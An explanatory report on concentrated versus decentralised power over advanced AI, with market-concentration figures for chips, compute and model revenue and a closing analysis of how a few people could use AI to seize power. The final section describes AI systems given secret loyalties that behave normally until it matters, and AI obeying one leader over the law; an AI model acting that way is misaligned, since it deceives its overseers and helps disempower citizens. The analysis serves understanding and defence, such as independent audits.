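# Concentrated or decentralised control of advanced AI: the arguments and how to test the labs' commitments

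## What does it mean for power over advanced AI to be concentrated or decentralised?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is expensive to build, and a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether power over the technology should stay with a few organisations or spread to many. In *Our principles* (26 April 2026), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, contrasted a future with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" with one in which power is held "in a decentralized way by people". He called the decentralised future much better and said OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

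Power over advanced AI is easier to reason about as several things than as a single thing that is either concentrated or decentralised. Separating them requires a few technical terms.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term in OpenAI's mission, is a lower bar and usually means AI that at least equals people at almost all of it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the word superintelligence typically refers to something hypothetical. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that President Trump signed an order in September 2026 requiring federal agencies to use that phrase for all AI, and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A US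 federal document that uses the phrase may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Developers train it by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the science, describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside the model's network. The weights are the product of training and can be stored in a set of files. Whoever holds those files can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour.

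An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training process. Someone who downloads the weights can alter the model but cannot retrace how its developer built it. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

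Compute is the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. Just running a large model takes a lot of compute, so a person who downloads one may still have to rent machines from a cloud company to use it.

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. American frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Labs differ in whether they publish their models' weights. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (August 2026) wrote that OpenAI kept its most powerful models closed but had released two smaller open-weight models the year before, that Anthropic had released none, and that virtually all the major Chinese developers published their weights.

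### Five things that can spread separately

AI companies have promised for years to "democratise" AI, but have meant different things by it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts the labs' usage into four meanings: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and its governance. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, similarly lists the benefits of AGI, access to it and governance of it as separate things to share. The political and military power that AI may confer is a fifth thing that can be concentrated or spread, because someone could hold it without owning a lab.

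Use is the simplest. It spreads when prices fall, when interfaces get easier and when more people have an internet connection.

The ability to build or modify AI spreads with model weights, but also with compute, data and skill. Seger and colleagues cite BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that more than a thousand volunteers developed over a year. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government helped fund it. Their other examples show that a developer can have less control over this ability than it thinks. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them publicly within about a week. Google researchers withheld the code for an image-cloning technique, but one person reproduced it in 11 days.

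Ownership and income concern who gets the money. Taxes and gifts of shares can spread it. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have a lab bind itself to donate part of its profits if they passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

Decisions about the rules cover what a model refuses to do, who may use it and when its owner withdraws it. Legislatures can make these decisions, and so can citizens' assemblies, which are groups of people chosen by lot to resemble the wider population.

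Political and military power is the ability to govern, coerce or persuade people with the help of AI. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power more generally as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. By that definition, a billion people who use a good chatbot have little power over the company that runs it.

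These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to discover poisons. A few licensed researchers might run the tool while everyone gets the medicines. If the public voted for that arrangement, democratic governance would have reduced access to the tool. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, since spreading use, development or profits is good only to the extent that the people affected want it. They suggest that anyone who merely means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of referring to democracy.

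That account of the word seems right, but it is hard to put into practice. A national legislature has authority only inside its borders, and a public consultation mostly reflects the views of people who choose to take part. Seger and colleagues acknowledge both limits. "Democratic governance" of AI can thus mean anything from a binding law to an advisory panel, and these transfer very different amounts of power.

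### A billion users and one owner

A hypothetical firm trains the best model in the world and offers it through an app that a billion people use. A tenth of them pay $20 a month, which brings in $24 billion a year, and the rest use it free. Use of this AI is widespread by any ordinary measure.

The weights, however, sit on the firm's own servers. Its nine directors can decide this afternoon that the model will no longer discuss a certain election, that the price will double, or that nobody in a certain country may log in, and users will find out afterwards. Users have access, meaning that they can use the model on terms its owner sets and can change. The firm has control, meaning that it decides how to train the model, what the model refuses, who may use it and when to withdraw it. The firm would keep all of that control even if another billion people gained access.

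Each of the five things would take a different change to spread, and most of the changes leave the others alone.

| What can spread | Who has it in the invented case | What would spread it | What the firm could still keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A billion people | Already widespread | The right to change the terms |
| Building and modifying | The firm's engineers | Publishing the weights | Its compute and its next model |
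| Ownership and income | The shareholders | Giving non-voting shares to a public fund | Every decision |
| Decisions about rules | Nine directors | A binding law or an elected body with a veto | The weights and the income |
| Political and military power | The firm, if it chooses to use its position | Courts, governments and rivals able to resist it | A large commercial lead |

How much the firm's control matters to a user depends on what that user can do about it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, accepts that concentrated control can make advanced capabilities widely available. It identifies the problem as dependence, which is worst when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A rival product does not by itself remove this dependence,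 because a hospital that has built its records and routines around the invented firm's model may know of three competitors and be unable to move to any of them.

"Control" has another common meaning in this field, and the two are easily confused. Researchers who worry about "loss of control" mean that AI systems might operate outside anyone's command. The invented firm could have perfect control of its model in that sense, which would make it more urgent to ask who controls the firm. In the August interview that Wheatley reported, Altman said he feared AI escaping human control, and also feared that people frightened by that prospect would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so leave AI in a few hands.

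### What the choice in *Our principles* leaves out

*Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, a news article in The Decoder about Altman's statement, points out that the alternative to concentration in his two futures is people equipped with AGI, rather than a field of competing providers. On that logic, the article observes, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as promoting decentralisation. The invented firm is in roughly the same position.

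The reading is fair to the sentence about the two futures, but Altman also wrote in the same statement that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, and that labs should not make those decisions alone. That concerns control, and The Decoder acknowledges it while asking how it would work when AI labs spend millions on political lobbying. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that they wanted many people, companies, communities and countries to be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". This goal goes beyond giving many people access to advanced AI, because it includes many companies and countries building it, whatever OpenAI then does to bring that about.

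The two futures also leave out governments, which were prominent when Altman spoke to his staff in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had set out three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists them as an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading labs, and a single firm so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and opposed the single firm. Under the inspectorate, several developers would carry on building but have to accept inspection and safety limits once their models reached set thresholds. Building would stay fairly dispersed, while one body would hold authority over the most important rules. Anyone calling that arrangement "concentrated" or "decentralised"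 therefore needs to say which of the five things they mean.

### When concentration becomes extreme

Companies dominate markets and governments command armies, but people don't usually see such ordinary concentrations of power as irreversible. Stead and Hobbs try to distinguish cases that would be different in kind. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI gives one actor, or a small group, enough economic, political or military power, or enough power over what people know and believe, to "severely disempower a majority of people". The disempowerment must also become entrenched, meaning that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

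A scenario must meet three conditions to fit the definition: AI helps an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the result lasts. Stead and Hobbs count unequal access to the best models or hardware as ways of acquiring power, but they also include a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all the economic benefit. Wide use therefore doesn't by itself prevent a developer from acquiring this kind of power. The invented firm with its billion users meets at most the first condition. Its power would count as "extreme" only if the firm also used its position to disempower most people and made that position impossible to dislodge.

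*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, sets a similar burden of proof: anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Stead and Hobbs's definition is better for sorting scenarios than for assessing the present situation, because "severely" is a matter of judgement and observers may not be sure that an order is irreversible until many people have tried and failed to reverse it.

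### The main positions

Rivals do not always describe one another's views accurately. In an April 2026 memo that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that Anthropic's story rested partly on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that this was a caricature. With that caution, the main positions are these:

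- 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* expresses the fear that AI could leave the vast majority of people with no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives.
- OpenAI and Anthropic favour keeping frontier models closed, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which compares industry views on release.
- Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face favour open weights.
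- *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with each release depending on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to regulate the most capable AI more strictly.
- Altman wants wide access to AI, democratic decisions about it and, for the most advanced systems, international inspection.
- *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentration nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, and makes the outcome depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

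## How concentrated is advanced AI today?

A chain of industries produces advanced AI. A few companies design specialised chips, others manufacture them, others buy them by the hundred thousand for their data centres, and the labs use those data centres to train models and serve customers. Several firms compete closely at some of these stages, while a single firm does nearly all the work at others.

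### Measuring concentration

Counting companies gives a poor picture of a market, since a giant and a start-up each count as one. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) instead, which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred firms of equal size score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

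If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000 and the effective number of firms is about 3.3. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 (fewer than about 5.6 effective firms) as highly concentrated. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. Merging the two smallest firms in the example would add 400 points, twice the product of their shares. These thresholds apply to mergers, so a company that grows large by outselling its rivals does not trigger them.

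### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that collects industry data, credits Nvidia with about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The second figure is higher because Nvidia's chips are more powerful than average. Epoch AI measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is based on the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

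Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a data graphic, covers only the last quarter of 2025, in the same unit. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share of that total was 65.5%. The index is about 4,800, far above the American threshold and equivalent to 2.1 effective firms.

Stead and Hobbs report a much higher share for Nvidia, 83% in the first quarter of 2026, but they measure it by the value of the chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* shows how measuring by value can inflate Nvidia's share. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, but for the years when Google was the only buyer of its own chips, it prices those at what Google paid suppliers such as Broadcom. The share of computing power is better for judging who could train a powerful model.

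Google is Nvidia's closest challenger. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), estimated that shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. However, third-quarter shipments were also about double those of nine months earlier, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a doubling time of nine months for the whole market. If the market kept to that pace, Google's share hardly changed over those nine months.

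Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced semiconductors, a category wider than AI chips, at around 90%. That share puts the index above 8,100 however the rest of the market is divided. For AI chips, Epoch AI says nearly the entire global supply passes through TSMC, with Huawei the main exception. TSMC depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

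Unlike an AI lab, a chip manufacturer such as TSMC doesn't control what a model will discuss or who can log in, but it can delay or refuse an order. Governments can use this bottleneck for their own ends. The US used export controls to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei had to build its chips through a separate, less advanced supply chain.

### Data centres

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership of compute is still less concentrated than the chip layer. If the five companies had equal shares, they would contribute only about 1,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

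Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That is hard to reconcile with the five companies' 71% share, because Meta and Oracle would then own less than 5% between them, and Meta's AI lab alone appears to have used more than that. The claim may combine two other figures. An earlier post by Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of AI compute to the five companies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) attributes roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing to three companies, but most cloud computing has nothing to do with AI.

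Most labs do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each lab uses from the labs' disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceX 0.62 million.

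Among those five, the index comes to about 2,200, the equivalent of about 4.5 equal-sized firms. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so no lab was close to dominating the others. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be as high as 2.5 million, but even that would raise the index only to about 2,450. The calculation leaves out Chinese labs and smaller developers, so it measures only how evenly matched the big American labs are.

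The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone used 10 to 15%, according to Epoch AI. The rest serves cloud customers and runs older systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts for Google and Meta. This compute could supply new competitors, but the biggest labs could also buy it up, and Epoch AI thinks they may hold a much larger share within a few years.

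A separate index for each layer does not show whether a company operates in more than one. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, runs a frontier lab and rents computers to Anthropic, a direct competitor. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The calculation above counts Anthropic as a fully separate firm, although it would struggle to operate if two or three suppliers refused to serve it.

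### Models, customers and revenue

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as much more crowded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on one widely used index of model quality on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four.

Revenue is much less evenly spread than model quality. Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, which means they earned about six times as much per unit of use as open models. Some of that premium pays for better models, but Brookings attributes it to lock-in, in which developers build their products around one company's interface and then find it costly and risky to switch. When OpenAI changed the way programs connected to its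 GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations.

If four companies split the 96% equally, the index for revenue would be about 2,300, and any unequal split would make it higher. On this rough estimate, the sale of AI models is also highly concentrated by the American standard, though less so than chip design.

| Layer | Share | Date | HHI (effective firms) | Source for the share |
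|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, 65.5% of computing power shipped by five designers | Late 2025 | About 4,800 (2.1) | Voronoi |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, around 90% of the most advanced chips | 2026 | At least 8,100 (at most 1.2) | Stead and Hobbs |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five companies, 71% | Late 2025 | At least 1,000 (at most 10) | Epoch AI |
| Compute used by five frontier labs | OpenAI, 28% of the five labs' total | December 2025 | About 2,200 (4.5) | Epoch AI |
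| Revenue from models | Closed models, 96% | Cited January 2026 | At least 2,300 if four firms take it all (at most 4.3) | Brookings |

### Why the leaders might pull away

Training a frontier model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion on training, and serving a customer costs $20 a year. A lab with 100 million customers needs $30 from each to break even in the first year, while a lab with 10 million needs $120. The larger lab can undercut the smaller one and still make a profit. Economists call this advantage economies of scale.

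The effect is extreme in ordinary software, because another copy costs almost nothing. Copying a model's weights also costs almost nothing, but every answer the model gives uses compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and about half to serving its products, according to Epoch AI. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's customers would therefore need about five and a half times as much compute per customer to match its research. That is a severe handicap, though smaller than the tenfold one it would face if serving customers took no compute.

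Leaders at most of the major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so a newcomer also has to outbid firms that already have customers. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a better model brings in more revenue, and the revenue buys more compute for the next model, an early lead can grow.

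In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They warned that the market might "tip" towards a dominant firm, and that companies might extend their power from one layer of the supply chain into the next.

In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, raises a similar worry on technical grounds. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more compute and data, so the best systems keep getting larger and more expensive, and the few organisations that can afford them might capture all the value. Barak compares these systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which gave way to personal computers. He calls concentration a possible "default path" but thinks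 that people, institutions and legislators can still choose another. Economies of scale favour a small number of large labs, but they don't determine whether that number is one or five.

### Why rivals stay close

Spending the most on research gives a lab an advantage that fades quickly if others can copy the results. One way to copy them is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Customers who buy access to a lab's model can collect its outputs for this purpose, so the lab has to detect and block those who do.

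Computing power also gets cheaper. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its flagship chip had in 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Matching the previous year's best model therefore gets cheaper each year, even as building a new best model gets more expensive. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on a quality index, at 60% of the price. Interconnects describes the result as perpetual catch-up, in which open models sharply reduce the cost of a task once they can do it, while closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

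*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over several years. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

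These lags depend on when they are measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Ergo was 175 days behind on its release. Earlier flagship releases were 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind, which suggests no steady trend. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

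The measured lag of open models depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of day. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work. Raschka's figures also cover only models on public sale, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

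The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

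### China's compute

The contrast between models and hardware is sharpest in China. Epoch AI estimates that the US has acquired about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on the same data, reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weak.

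*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Together, these shortfalls give Huawei roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

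Satellite photographs show the same gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible on and around the buildings, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips were inside. They put the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This compares only one site in each country, but Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

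Smuggling makes the national totals less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. That implies a national total of about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

Despite having so little hardware, China has produced a model about three months behind the best one sold to the public. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, attributes this to three American inputs: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and distillation from American models. In November 2026 the US government and the American labs moved to block all three. If Parekh is right about their importance, the lag should grow as Chinese developers come to rely on Huawei. He depicts the American lead growing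 to nine months, from between three and six.

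## How could a few people controlling superintelligence gain power over everyone else?

Going from commercial dominance to political power would take several steps, which 80,000 Hours describes in its profile of the problem. First, AI would replace the people whose cooperation large projects now need. Automated research would then put one developer far ahead of the others, giving whoever controls its systems abilities nobody else has. Those people would use these abilities to gain political power through wealth, persuasion or force, and would make themselves very hard to remove.

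Some routes to power don't require every step. A president with an obedient AI-run army, for example, could seize a country without any lead over foreign developers. But the extreme outcome, in which a handful of people decide everyone's future, probably requires most of the steps.

### Doing without people

Anyone who runs a large organisation depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, according to 80,000 Hours. Workers can strike, resign or talk to journalists, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader who wants to do something monstrous has to persuade, deceive or frighten many of them into helping.

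Leaders need other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did the work, a leader would need only the systems' obedience. That would be a large change, though the need for human cooperation has never been a perfect check on power. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not refuse on those grounds.

This check could fail without AI taking over every job. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of all occupations only by 2116. The two questions sound nearly identical, so the 69-year gap suggests that such forecasts depend heavily on wording. A power grab, meaning a small group's seizure of control over a government or another major institution without legitimate authority, requires much less automation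 than either. The group has to replace the people who could stop it, such as soldiers, police officers, senior officials and the lab's own engineers. Soldiers are probably the hardest to replace, because the group needs people or machines to control the streets, so automating armies matters more to this argument than automating office work.

Office automation would still weaken everyone else's position. If employers no longer need people's labour, wages may fall, more income will go to the owners of capital, and a general strike will have little effect.

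### How a lead of a few months could grow

Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because each month would bring more progress.

As with the lag of open-weight models, the effect is easy to calculate if ability grows by steady doublings and the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay:

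leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time has to come from a measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a three-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about 1.8 times the follower's. Faster doubling would change the picture:

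| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| Half a month (about two weeks) | 6 | 64 times |

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, or a few days' work. If the follower's model is at that level, a leader with a 1.8-fold lead would have a model that can handle tasks of about 48 hours. With a 64-fold lead, the leader's model could handle tasks of about 1,730 hours, or 43 working weeks.

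Time horizons are only a proxy for power. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can complete a programming project 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as good at winning an election or running a factory. Power also depends on money, legal authority, weapons and other people's acquiescence, none of which doubles every few months. In some contests, though, a small advantage can be enough to win. For example, the first side to find a flaw in its enemy's software may be able to disable that software before the enemy finds a flaw to exploit.

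The measurements are uncertain too. When METR (2026) updated its method in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times the central estimate. That margin is wider than the 1.8-fold gap a three-month lead would produce at today's pace, so such a test might not reliably distinguish a leader from a follower. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

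### Would research by AI accelerate that much?

The 64-fold figure is based on a doubling time about one-seventh as long as the one METR measured. Whether automation could shorten the doubling time that much depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research.

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research, so that doubling the AI's ability doubles the rate of research. Let *r* be the number of times the AI's ability doubles each time the lab doubles its total research effort to date. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow.

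There are good reasons to think *r* might be low. Easy discoveries tend to come first. Experiments also need chips, which a smarter program can't produce just by thinking, so a lab with a million AI researchers might not have enough computers for their experiments. However, better researchers waste fewer experiments. Nobody has measured *r* under full automation, because no lab has fully automated its research. 80,000 Hours accepts that this runaway feedback, which it calls an intelligence explosion, may not happen, or may end quickly and let developers who are behind catch up.

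Even a strong explosion has to last for a while before a short lead becomes overwhelming. Suppose a lab has a three-month lead, and the time its AI takes to double in capability fell from 3.6 months to half a month only one month ago. Over the last three months, its capability went through about 0.56 doublings at the old pace and two at the new one, so it is about 5.9 times as capable as its follower. The gap reaches the full 64-fold only if the faster pace lasts for the whole three months. During that time, the follower might steal the leader's work, hire its staff or persuade a government to step in.

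Close competition is the other main reason to doubt that one lab will pull far ahead of the rest. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three or four months on some public tests, partly because developers can train on a rival's outputs. But if the leading lab kept its best model for itself, rivals could not train on that model's outputs, and outsiders comparing products on sale would not see the lead growing. The relevant measure is the internal–external gap, the difference between the best model a lab uses itself and the best it offers outsiders.

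Competition might also keep power balanced among the leading labs without preserving anyone else's influence. If three labs stayed level and five people made the decisions at each, fifteen people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They could restrain one another, but they could also make a deal with one another. Cotra considers deliberately keeping several companies level and thinks it would be hard to do. Keeping them level also conflicts with safety, because a tighter race leaves each lab less time to make sure its systems obey anyone.

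### Turning capability into political power

If one lab does get far ahead, Cotra thinks ordinary institutions might be unable to defend themselves against its AI without using that same AI. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair the flaws that other AI systems can find. If auditors, police forces and armies came to depend on AI in the same way, and only one company's systems were good enough, the state would have to trust its defence to that company. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI to develop advanced weapons. Cotra says both possibilities depend on very fast progress. To prevent them, she is interested in requiring labs to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law.

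Wealth is a more familiar way to turn an advantage into power. A developer whose systems did much of a country's work could fund political parties, buy media companies or threaten to invest elsewhere. So far, AI money has had mixed results in American politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million, from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. This is reassuring about present conditions but is little evidence about extreme ones. 80,000 Hours notes that no company currently earns as much as 1% of the world's economic output. A company that earned a fifth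 of it would have a very different kind of influence, even if its campaign funds failed.

Wealth could also bring power less directly. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax instead, governments would have more reason to please the companies. Elections would continue, but AI might change the economy several times between them.

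Persuasive AI would make it easier for a few people to gain power. 80,000 Hours imagines two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, that want to merge. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which run on Apex or Paradox models, whether the merger is a good idea, and get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. No censorship is needed, but the scenario assumes that people consult few other sources and that rival companies, foreign broadcasters and suspicious neighbours fail to change their minds.

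Force is the quickest route and the one with the best historical record to learn from. Coups are almost unknown in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes been enough, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), name three risk factors that could make such seizures possible even in countries that now seem safe:

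- **Loyalty to leaders.** A head of state or company might have AI systems that obey that person rather than the law or the ordinary chain of command. No official or soldier would then be in a position to refuse.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone might give AI systems a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The systems would behave normally until it mattered, including in a government or army that believed it was in charge of them.
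- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones able to use AI for strategy, cyberattack or weapons development at the highest level, and everybody else would lack the means to resist.

An AI's secret loyalty is harder to find if the people looking for it have much weaker AI than the people who hid it, which is one reason to want independent audits before armies rely on an AI system. If a military AI openly takes orders from one person, legislators can see this and refuse to fund it.

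The leader of a coup in one country would still be far from controlling the world. No government today makes all the important decisions, and foreign powers with AI and nuclear weapons would remain. But a successful coup would give the new ruler money, data centres and an army that could be used to gain more power.

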